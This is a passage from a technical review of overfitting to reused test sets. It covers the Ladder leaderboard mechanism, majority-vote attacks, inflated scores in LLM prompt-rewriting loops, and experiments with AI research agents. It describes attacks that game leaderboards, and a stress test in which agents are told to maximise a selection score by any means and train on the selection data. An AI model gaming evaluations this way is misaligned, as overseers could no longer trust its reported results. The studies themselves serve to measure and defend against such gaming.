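A list that passes step 2 beats 50% by only about 1.3 points on average. But every kept list leans slightly towards the hidden answers, and the errors in different lists are unrelated, so in a majority vote the errors largely cancel while the small leanings add up.

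In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) also used the lists that scored below 50%, after reversing all their answers. With 1,000 submissions on 1,000 questions, the combined list scored about 80%. The best of 1,000 random lists would average about 55%. On new questions, both would score 50%.

With k submissions on n questions, the attack raises the score above chance by an amount of order √(k/n), for k up to about n. In Zheng's version the gain starts out at roughly 0.32 × √(k/n), so 100 submissions on 1,000 questions add about 10 points. Finding a single random list that scores as well would take billions of attempts. Rounding the scores barely helps. Blum and Hardt show that the attack works as long as the published scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, which is 1.6 points for 4,000 questions. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, was rounding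 to 0.001 points.

Few competitors would submit random answers, but a team acting in good faith could get a milder version of the same effect by trying many weak ideas, keeping those that happened to raise its leaderboard score, and averaging the resulting models.

### The Ladder mechanism

The attack fails if the leaderboard withholds most of the scores. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a machine-learning textbook, gives the reason why withholding them may be acceptable. Under what *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle, a researcher cares only whether a model improved on the previous best. The Ladder mechanism, which Blum and Hardt designed, publishes just enough to answer that question. With higher scores better, it works as follows:

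1. Choose a margin η, such as 0.01.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden test set.
3. If the score beats the published record by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. It becomes the new record.
4. Otherwise, show the old record again and reveal nothing else.

If the record is 0.80, submissions that score 0.30 and 0.806 both get the reply 0.80, while one that scores 0.813 gets 0.81. Zheng showed that a simpler version, which displays each participant's best score so far rounded to the nearest multiple of η, works nearly as well.

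Blum and Hardt measure accuracy by the *leaderboard error*, the largest gap at any point in the competition between the published record and the true quality of the best submission so far. If Rₜ is the record published after submission t, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the true scores of the submissions, the leaderboard error is the largest value of

|Rₜ − max(q₁, ..., qₜ)|

over all t from 1 to k. Nobody has to know the true quality of the other submissions, which is what makes the problem manageable.

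The proof limits how much a searcher could learn from the leaderboard. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and each new record must beat the last by a margin η, so the record can rise only about 1/η times. A list of when the record rose, and to what value, captures everything the leaderboard has revealed. With a margin of 0.1 and 1,000 submissions, that list takes at most about 180 bits, whereas publishing every score on a 1,000-question test could reveal up to 10,000 bits. Because so few histories are possible, the standard bound for candidates fixed in advance can cover every submission the searcher might make under any of them.

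A small margin η lets the record rise more often, and the resulting leak can cause an error of order √(log k / (ηn)), while a large margin leaves the record out of date by up to η. Setting these two errors equal gives η³ = log k / n, and so a leaderboard error of order (log k / n)^(1/3), apart from a further logarithmic term in n. The number of submissions, k, now appears only inside a logarithm.

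Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the dependence on n with a randomised version, the Shaky Ladder, which adds noise both to the comparison with the record and to the score it publishes. The noise hides the influence of any single test item. Without constants and logarithms, the rates compare like this:

| Test items | Candidates fixed in advance, n^(−1/2) | Shaky Ladder, n^(−0.4) | Ladder, n^(−1/3) |
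|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

With its constants included, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees, for 1,000 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, an error below about 0.4 with 1,000 test items and about 0.04 with a million. Such bounds cover the most damaging searcher possible, so typical errors should be far smaller, but the bounds are too loose to confirm a record that rose by 0.8 points.

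### How the same comparison both creates and limits bias

Comparing each score with the record causes selection bias when any gain, however small, counts as an improvement. Among 100 equally good candidates, this rule accepts 4.2 false improvements on average, and each one raises the record. Requiring a margin of two standard errors lowers the average to about 0.7.

Withholding all scores except new records protects the test in a different way, because the attacker learns nothing useful from most random lists. Records also become rarer as the search goes on, so Blum and Hardt point out that such an attacker collects only about log k useful lists, which limits the bias to order √(log k / n). An AI agent that can read the scores of its discarded candidates doesn't face this limit, even if its loop requires a margin before keeping anything.

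Hardt showed how an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy questions can keep setting records. The attacker first gets those questions wrong on purpose, then corrects a few with each submission, so the total keeps rising and the leaderboard keeps publishing scores. Each published score also reveals how well the attacker's random answers to the other questions did. Hardt used this idea to prove that no method can beat the n^(−1/3) rate if it publishes nearly exact scores whenever it updates the record. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the harm from the majority-vote attack. On a test of 10,000 items, that is three percentage points, which is too much noise for a leaderboard whose leaders are less than a point apart.

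### Choosing the margin automatically

Organisers rarely know in advance which margin will suit a whole competition. Blum and Hardt's *parameter-free* Ladder calculates one for each submission. It compares the new submission with the current best item by item, takes the standard deviation s of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n, which is one standard error.

Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the incumbent on a test of 1,000 questions. If the two differ on 50 questions, with the new model right on 30 and the incumbent right on 20, the margin is 0.7 points and the gain counts. If they differ on 300 questions, the margin is 1.7 points and the same gain doesn't count.

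In a simulation of the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels, this version kept the error within the range expected from the best of k random lists. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. It therefore did little harm to honest competitors, though that contest had shown hardly any overfitting to prevent.

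The test is lenient, roughly equivalent to a 15% significance level, and Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because it ignores both repeated testing and learning from earlier scores. Zheng found a way around it. The attacker submits a list of half 1s and half 0s, then swaps one 1 with one 0 in each new attempt. If both answers were wrong, the swap gains two questions, and the required margin is only about 1.4. Correcting one answer at a time would fail because the margin for a single change is one question, exactly the amount gained. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) proposes another variant, which publishes an estimate from resampled test data instead of the actual score. It did better than the Ladder in that paper's experiments, but Hardt notes that it has no stronger theoretical guarantee.

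### What the guarantee does not cover

The Ladder's guarantee applies to a searcher with one account. For M accounts, Zheng proves a larger error bound, of order (M log k / n)^(1/3). A participant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, so the mechanism offers no protection. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of for each team, an approach that doesn't depend on who owns which account.

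It also assumes a single metric. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards with several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, where users can choose how to weight them. A submission that sets no record under one weighting may set one under another, so there are many more chances for results to reveal information about the test set. For any fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria itself grows like log k, the test set must grow like √k. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000.

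They tested this with a version of the majority-vote attack on four sets of language-model tests. The attacker submitted thousands of "routers", programs that pass each question to one of two existing models by a random rule, and then combined the most promising rules by vote. In one setup, the leaderboard revealed only new records on the overall score, however small the improvement. The final router then ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials on average, with a range of 0.8% to 76% across the four sets. The average rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard also revealed task-by-task scores for every router that no single earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task.

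A margin reduced false winners under both scoring methods, but much more when only the overall score counted. On one set of five tests, a half-point margin lowered the rate of false winners from 56% to 8.4% with the overall score alone, and from 93.2% to 66.8% with task-by-task scores. Larger margins lowered the rate further but could also keep genuine improvements out of the published record, which eventually made it less accurate.

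These results weaken a popular explanation for why heavily used test sets often remain reliable, as they have in most Kaggle competitions. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. That explanation is less reassuring for language models, which developers now compare on many tasks at once. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development, without a deliberate attack, runs into the problem.

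Finally, the guarantee covers only new data of the same kind, scored by the same evaluator. If the hidden answers leak, a competitor can set a record without learning anything from the leaderboard. If a program exploits a fault in the evaluator, the Ladder will publish its score as if it were a real improvement.

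## Controlled experiments on loops that keep only improvements

Two studies from 2026 used held-out data to measure overfitting in loops run by language models, and their findings seem to conflict. In one, final scores were as much as 20 points too high, while in the other, AI research agents barely overfitted in runs of up to several hundred rounds.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions. The starting instruction was one sentence long, such as "Classify the question." Each round, or generation, worked like this:

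1. Show the model its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong.
2. Have it write four new versions of the instruction.
3. Score all four on the selection set, which contains the same n questions in every generation.
4. If the best of the four beats the current instruction, keep it. Otherwise keep the current one.

The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Most runs used small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Scores on 600 held-out questions per task measured how good an instruction really was.

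Two quantities describe the error. *Inflation* is an instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy. *Overstatement* is the gain on the selection set minus the held-out gain. Suppose the first instruction scores 50% on the selection set and 45% on held-out questions, and the last scores 75% and 55%. The last instruction's inflation is 20 points, but the overstatement is only 15, because the selection set was already 5 points easier than the held-out questions for the first instruction.

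### A formula for the overstatement

Hu and Tang write a candidate's measured gain over the incumbent as

measured gain = Δ + c + η

Here Δ is the true gain, c is an error that all four candidates share because they face the same incumbent and the same questions, and η is the candidate's own error. The true gains have a standard deviation of s, and the candidates' own errors have a standard deviation of e. If all of these follow normal distributions and are independent, the expected overstatement for the best-scoring candidate is

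(1 − h²)σκ + E[c], where σ² = s² + e² and h² = s²/σ²

The constant κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate, and is about 1.03 for four candidates. The winner's expected lead over its generation's average is therefore σκ. A share h² of that lead is real and the rest is luck. E[c], the average shared error, is zero on fresh questions.

For example, suppose s is 7 points and e² is 0.06/n, values within the range the experiments produced. With 16 questions, e is 6.1 points and the expected overstatement is 4.2 points. With 256 questions, e is 1.5 points and the expected overstatement is 0.3 points. If the candidates barely differ, so that s is only 1 point, the expected overstatement with 16 questions rises to 6.2 points, and only 3% of the winner's lead is real.

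The formula describes the best-scoring candidate whether or not the loop accepts it. Acceptance adds more bias when most proposals are harmful. For example, a single candidate whose true effect is a loss of one standard error beats the incumbent about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured effect is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the log shows an average gain of about half a standard error.

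Most proposals were harmful. In separate runs that scored every candidate on the held-out questions, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites on TREC were improvements, since a one-sentence instruction is easy to beat. But after the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. The average later rewrite lost between 0.2 and 13.5 points. Stronger models' rewrites were harmful about as often.

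The data fit the formula fairly well. With 16 questions, the winner's real lead over its generation was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. Across all settings and selection-set sizes, the formula's prediction of this share was off by an average of 6 percentage points. The researchers also compared the formula, adjusted for acceptance, with the changes that ordinary loops accepted in their first generation. With 16 questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, close to the predicted 9.0. Individual predictions missed by more, in both directions. On Banking77, for example, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0.

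### What happened over whole runs

For the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down the design and the hypotheses before the first run. Each loop ran for 20 generations, with eight random seeds per setting. The wrong answers in step 1 came from a separate pool of questions, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. These are the averages, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Held-out gain, n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 | Final inflation, n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
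|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

Final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. This drop in the gap was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 questions, a log of the scores could mislead a reader, because the score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

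Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, though they required 16 times as many evaluations. They had no clear benefit on the other two tasks. The evidence that these loops make a model worse is much weaker than the evidence that they inflate scores. In three exploratory runs on Banking77 with 16 questions, held-out accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 points. In the eight pre-registered runs, it fell by only 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

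### Lock-in

When the best score so far is inflated, the keep-if-better rule can discard a better candidate. Hu and Tang call this effect *lock-in*. It is weaker when a rewrite is similar enough to the incumbent to get right the same questions that the incumbent got right by luck.

Several measurements fit this account. With 16 questions, the incumbent's inflation, minus the starting instruction's, averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 in the last ten. When changes were accepted against an already selected incumbent, their measured gains were 5.2 points too high, compared with 9.7 under the model for fresh questions. A lucky incumbent would produce that pattern, because its luck lowers every challenger's measured gain.

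It is less clear that lock-in does any harm. In the runs that scored every candidate on held-out questions, 16% of candidates in the last generations scored higher than the incumbent on those questions, but only 1.7% did on the selection set. The loop may therefore have discarded some good rewrites, though nearly all of the apparent improvements it missed were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so many may not have been real improvements.

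Lock-in can also protect a loop by blocking harmful rewrites. The researchers tested this by drawing a new selection set of 64 TREC questions in every generation. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when it reused its questions, and a larger share of them were harmful. The final held-out gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 with reused questions. Three runs in one setting can't establish the net effect of lock-in, especially as the runs with fresh questions also had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

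### Stricter acceptance rules

If a loop accepts too many lucky candidates, an obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence. Hu and Tang tried three rules over whole runs:

- *McNemar's test* looks only at questions on which the candidate and the incumbent disagree, and accepts the candidate if it wins significantly more of them. At the 5% level it needs at least five wins and no losses.
- *Select-then-confirm* picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
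- A *Bayes gate* uses earlier test runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are, and accepts a candidate only if its expected true gain is positive.

When measurement errors are independent, the Bayes gate requires a margin of −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite, s is the standard deviation of true effects, and e is now the standard error of the whole measured gain. If the average rewrite loses 7 points, s is 7 and e is 8, the margin is about 9 points. If adding questions reduces e to 2, the margin drops to about 0.6 points. The version in the experiments also allowed for the error that candidates share.

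None of the three beat the keep-if-better rule. With 16 questions, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower on average and the Bayes gate 2.1 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test missed most of the gain available on TREC, where it ended 7.4 points lower with the small model and 12.3 points lower with the larger one.

The Bayes gate looked better when the researchers replayed single decisions with 16 fresh questions each. It gained 0.28 points of held-out accuracy per decision, while the keep-if-better rule lost 0.47. Most of the benefit came from accepting changes less often, in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the changes were harmful under either rule. When the selection set is reused, lock-in may already be limiting how many changes are accepted, which would leave a stricter rule less to improve.

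*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) reports more success with an acceptance test that works like a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the candidate at each question where the candidate and the incumbent disagree. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate when the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the loop can check after every question and stop early. This limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 such candidates could still accept up to five of them on average.

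The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models, with 40 questions for selection and 120 held out. In some runs the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, and removing it was the only large improvement available. In those runs, the keep-if-better rule accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no held-out gain. The betting test accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. When no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random, the keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run and the betting test accepted almost none. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under the keep-if-better rule. The largest lost nothing, but none of its accepted changes had helped.

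The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Shawn mainly counts bad acceptances, while Hu and Tang compare final accuracy, and a loop can accept many useless changes and still reach the same final accuracy. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, both of Shawn's rules gained 57 points. The planted improvement was also so large that even a strict test was very likely to accept it. With a milder handicap worth 18 points, the betting test recovered 14 and the keep-if-better rule recovered all 18. On TREC, roughly half or more of the final gain came after the first generation, often in steps that a strict test on 16 questions would tend to reject.

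A stricter rule may be more useful when conditions change between measurements. On a shopping site, for example, a new search ranking can beat the record because it ran in a better week. *PEAR* (2026) describes a system that replaces the keep-if-better rule with up to four stages of testing, from replayed data to long trials on real users. A candidate moves to the next stage only if it beats the current stage's baseline by a statistically significant margin. Two of the resulting strategies raised orders per daily user by 2.7% and 3.3%. Those trials compared the strategies with baselines, so they do not show how much the acceptance rule contributed.

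### Newer models and published optimisers

The inflated scores might have come from weak models or from a crude loop. Hu and Tang checked both possibilities. They gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction to start from, and they ran two published tools that use a language model to improve instructions. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, revises them after studying their failures, and returns the one with the best score on its selection set. MIPROv2 has a model write a fixed set of instructions and then searches among them with Bayesian optimisation. The average gains, in points, were:

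| Search and task | On the selection set, n = 16 | Held-out, n = 16 | On the selection set, n = 256 | Held-out, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

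With 16 questions in the selection set, the gain measured on that set was larger than the held-out gain every time. A small selection set can still be a reasonable choice, because each candidate takes fewer evaluation calls to score. In the GEPA rows, which compare runs at 2,250 evaluation calls, the runs with 16 questions built up 91 candidates on average and those with 256 only nine, and the final programs were about equally good on TREC. MIPROv2 searched nearly the same instructions with both selection sets, and the larger set roughly doubled its held-out gain on TREC.

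The inflated number is the one a user sees while the tool is running. These figures don't show that the tools' published results are wrong. The paper that introduced GEPA, for example, reports accuracy on separate test sets.

### Checking the gain on an audit set

A modest number of extra questions can correct the average error in the measured gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the latest one on 64 questions not used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection questions uses on its candidates. The gain on the selection set had been 10.8 points too high on average, and the extra scoring removed that bias.

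A single audit is still imprecise. Its typical error was 5.7 points, down from 15.5 for the gain on the selection set, but almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2. Doubling the audit to 128 questions reduced the error to 4.4 points, and detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. For loops that already used 256 selection questions, the 64-question audit was unbiased but noisier than the selection set, so its typical error was larger, at 6.7 points against 4.7.

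Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, estimate something close to how well a whole tuning procedure would do if somebody ran it again and used the result on new data. After the search, they freeze a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly split a separate pool of questions in half. They use one half to set each candidate's weight and the other to score the weighted mix, then average the scores over ten splits.

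On mathematics and law questions, reporting the best candidate's score gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, averaged over 11 models. In 176 comparisons testing whether tuning had beaten the default instruction, this method agreed with the reference 109 times, while the split-half method agreed 167 times.

That comparison favours the split-half method, because the reference value uses the same weighting rule. A candidate that scores 10 points higher also gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to the plain average of the shortlist. The winner may therefore exceed the reference partly because it is a better candidate, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures mix estimation error with the difference between the two rules.

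*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) suggests using a loop as its own control by running it again with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help. Any gain in these runs must come from selection. *Phantom Gains* (2026) applies a similar idea to models trained on their own output, and Hu and Tang cite it as evidence that gains from such training can be artefacts of the evaluation. The paper's released data include the number of correct answers for every problem and every saved version of each model, so others can recompute the results.

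### Agents that learn only whether they set a record

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) asked why machine-learning research seems to overfit so little despite reusing its test data. They had Claude Opus agents repeatedly edit a training script, train a model and request feedback from the selection set. The eight datasets covered census records, gene expression, film reviews, two kinds of image classification, image generation, language modelling and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

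Some agents saw each model's full score, while others saw a single bit showing whether the model had beaten the record. This *one-bit Ladder* reveals even less than the original Ladder, which shows a rounded score whenever the record rises by a margin. On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as those with full scores, or slightly better, when tested on held-out data. Each condition had only three runs per dataset, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. According to the researchers, a yes or no is enough because the agents mostly choose between quite different strategies.

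As with the original Ladder, counting the possible feedback histories limits how much an agent can overfit. The agents could submit 50 models and set seven records. The first model always sets a record, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 submissions. With the training data and random seeds fixed, at most 14 million models could therefore be the seventh record holder. The bound for N candidates fixed in advance is

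ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

ε is the largest plausible gap between a model's score on the selection set and its true accuracy, n is the number of examples and δ is the allowed chance of error. Bertran and colleagues divided a total error chance of 5% equally among the seven records. With 5,000 examples, ε is 2.4 percentage points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. A tighter formula for classification accuracy gave limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets. The observed gaps between selection and held-out scores ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points. When the intervals around an early and a late record don't overlap, the agent has made real progress.

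### Reproducing a result from a short prompt

In a second test, Bertran and colleagues examined what the agents had learned from the selection set. If an agent's best model scores well because of quirks in that data, a brief description of the method shouldn't be enough to reproduce the score. They had one agent summarise the winning strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), then gave a fresh agent only the summary, the training data and some starter code. For one film-review classifier, the summary listed a standard pretrained model and a few training settings.

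With summaries of either 32 or 64 tokens, the fresh agents came within 5% of the original score for 38 of 41 record-setting models. Agents that received a blank summary did only about as well as the original agents' first attempts. In a separate language-modelling test, a strategy with about 30 non-standard choices survived compression to 16 tokens, but performance dropped sharply at eight.

The 5% criterion is too coarse to rule out mild overfitting. If the original model scored 94%, a copy that scored 90% would pass. The formal guarantee for short prompts is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token summaries that the same bound allows a gap of about 20 points on 5,000 examples. The guarantee also applies only to the copy, not to the original model.

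To see whether the test could detect overfitting, the researchers tried to cause some. They told agents to maximise the score on the selection set by any means and gave them the examples and answers in it. For five of the eight tasks they also shrank the selection set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, and for two they added wrong labels. The agents trained their models on the selection set. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the selection score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. They also failed on 6 of the other 64, so a failure to reproduce isn't proof of overfitting.

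### Why the two studies differ

Leaving the stress test aside, the experiments compare as follows:

| | Hu and Tang, main study | Bertran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection set | 16 to 256 questions | 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens of text |
| Candidates per run | About 80 | Up to several hundred with full scores, up to 50 with one bit |
| What the loop changes | A short instruction | A training script |
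| What the searcher learns from the selection set | Which candidate won, if any | The score, or one bit |
| Final score minus held-out score | 1 to 20 points | 0.0 to 1.9 points (one-bit runs, classification) |

The size of the selection set is the most likely explanation. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 12.5 points on 16 questions, 3.1 on 256 and 0.7 on 5,000. Hu and Tang's formula also gives a smaller overstatement for larger sets. In the earlier example, the overstatement of one winning candidate was 4.2 points with 16 questions and 0.3 with 256, and it would be about 0.02 with 5,000. Their main study varied only the size of the selection set, and inflation fell in every setting as the set grew.

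Neither the number of tries nor the narrow feedback can explain the difference. The agents that barely overfitted often made more tries. In Hu and Tang's main study, the selection set could affect a run only through the choice made in each generation, which was one of four candidates or none. Over 20 generations, that comes to at most 46 bits of information, about the same as 50 yes-or-no answers. With 5,000 examples, 50 bits allow little overfitting, but with 16 questions, a similar amount still allowed inflation of 13 to 20 points.

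The agents in the stress test could see the selection examples and trained on them, which explains the result of that test. The searcher could not see the selection examples in either main experiment, so access to the data does not explain why the main results disagree.

The kind of artefact might matter, because a change to a training script can have a larger and more consistent effect than a reworded instruction. But editing code doesn't protect a loop that has little data. In Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, an agent edited a program that combines professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The loop kept a change if it reduced the forecast error over 65 quarters. The agent couldn't alter the evaluator, and a log recorded every attempt. Shin assembled the held-out data, covering 2017 to 2025, only after the search had ended. Over three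 runs and 661 experiments, the forecast errors compared with a simple average of the forecasts were:

| Run | Search data | Held-out data | Held-out data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% lower | 5% lower | 14% lower |
| 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower | 26% lower |
| 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher | 17% higher |

All three programs looked like clear improvements during the search, but one did worse than the simple average on the 36 held-out quarters. Some of the decline may reflect a changing economy instead of overfitting, and 36 quarters are too few to establish statistically that even the other two were improvements. Run 3 also had a better search score than Run 1, so the search scores did not show which program would fail.

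Giving Bertran and colleagues' agents only 16 or 256 selection examples, without letting them see the data, would test the explanation more directly. The stress test reduced some selection sets but also gave the agents direct access to them. Until someone tests these two changes separately, the effect of a small selection set on such research agents can only be inferred from other loops.

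## Evidence on exploration under a keep-if-better rule

Even a search that measures every candidate perfectly can get stuck at a local optimum. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) showed how severe this problem can be, using a simulated robot in a maze. Six sensors measure the robot's distance to the walls, four more indicate the rough direction of the goal, and a small neural network turns the readings into movement. The search must find a network that drives the robot to the goal within a fixed time.

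### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with two different scores. The algorithm keeps a population of 250 networks, selects the highest-scoring ones and makes modified copies of them.

- In *objective search*, a network scores higher the closer its robot is to the goal when time runs out.
- In *novelty search*, a network scores higher the further its robot stops from the places where other robots stopped.

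The program calculates a robot's novelty as the average squared distance from its stopping point to the k nearest others, drawn from both the current population and an archive of earlier robots. A robot scores close to zero if it stops in a crowded corner and highly if it stops in an empty part of the maze, even if it has moved away from the goal. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to end the run.

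Each run could test up to 250,000 networks. As a control, some runs selected parents at random.

| Selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search solved the medium maze in about 18,000 evaluations on average, while objective search, which rewards closeness to the goal, needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, objective search worked no better than choosing parents at random.

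The layout of the hard maze explains the failure. Some dead ends come close to the goal, while the route to the goal begins by leading away from it. A robot that drives into one of these dead ends therefore scores well, while one that has learned only the first part of the real route stops far from the goal and scores badly. Robots that score badly leave few descendants, so the search loses the partial solutions it needs. In a typical run, the robots' stopping points cluster in the dead ends.

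Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports that objective search failed in all 50 runs on each of two harder mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that objective search failed in all 100 runs on an even more deceptive maze, while novelty search succeeded in 48.

Researchers designed these mazes to mislead, so Lehman and Stanley's second task is a fairer test. A two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres and those from objective search averaged 2.88 metres. More than 40% of the objective runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps, because falling forwards scores better than a clumsy first attempt at walking.

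Neither method was a keep-if-better loop. Objective search kept a population of networks, and the algorithm protected unusual ones from direct competition. A loop that makes small random changes to a single best result would probably get stuck at least as easily, but Lehman and Stanley didn't test one.

### When the space is too large for novelty

Novelty search rewards any difference, so in a large enough space it might keep producing new behaviour forever without reaching the goal. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the hard maze's outer walls, which let robots earn high novelty scores by wandering outside the maze in slightly different directions. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs and objective search in 2, a difference that was not significant.

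Their main reply is that a large space of possible descriptions need not be a problem. They put the walls back and recorded each robot's position 200 times per run, so that 400 numbers described its behaviour instead of two. Novelty search still found the goal without a significant slowdown. They suggest this works because the networks start small and grow, so the search finds simple behaviours before chaotic ones. But the walls still limited where the robots could go, so the result is better evidence about detailed descriptions than about open space.

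One proposal for open spaces is a minimal criterion, which counts a candidate's novelty only if the candidate meets some basic condition, such as staying inside the maze. Another option is to reward novelty and progress together. When Mouret tried this on the maze in 2009, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but the combination found more exact ones.

Novelty search also depends on how "different" is defined. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Two robots in opposite parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so the program treated a promising route and a dead end as the same behaviour. Choosing a good description therefore builds some knowledge of the problem into the search.

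*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues that a search can solve deceptive problems without rewarding variety if it splits the objective into parts. In the maze, for example, it scores each region separately, so a robot that does well in one region can survive despite a poor total.

### Ten weeks with one agent

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (August 2026), Safdar and Saadeldin studied a loop that used the keep-if-better rule. A single agent spent ten weeks designing an image classifier, running about 100 experiments over about 2,400 GPU hours. The classifier was a vision transformer. Most vision transformers compare different positions in an image, but this one had to compare feature channels, each of which records where one kind of pattern appears, so standard recipes were of limited use.

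For each experiment, the agent read its research log, wrote down one change and the reason for it, and trained the modified model. Rejected changes stayed in the log but not in the code.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first experiment contributed 21.41 of those 26.92 points, or about 80%. It added a feedforward layer, a standard component that the weak starting design lacked, so the figure partly reflects how easy the first step was. The figure also depends on the order of the changes, since accuracy fell by only 1.07 points when the agent later tried removing the layer from a much better design.

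After that, progress slowed:

| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 |
| 7 to 13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 |
| 14 to 42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 |

Experiment 30 set the last record of this phase, and none of the next twelve beat it. Some of the six late successes may have been luck, since a score near 95% on the usual 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.2 points.

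The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers, let it change the model's code more freely, and asked it to base its ideas on earlier work. Accuracy rose another 1.5 points over the next 25 experiments, compared with about 1.0 point during the 29-experiment plateau.

The agent got stuck again on ImageNet-1K, a much larger image collection, where it kept only two of 18 changes. The better one simplified the attention calculation in the last stage of the model and raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The next five experiments were all variations on it:

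- a different amount of simplification in each stage;
- a different amount in each block;
- a version that used only some of the simplified components;
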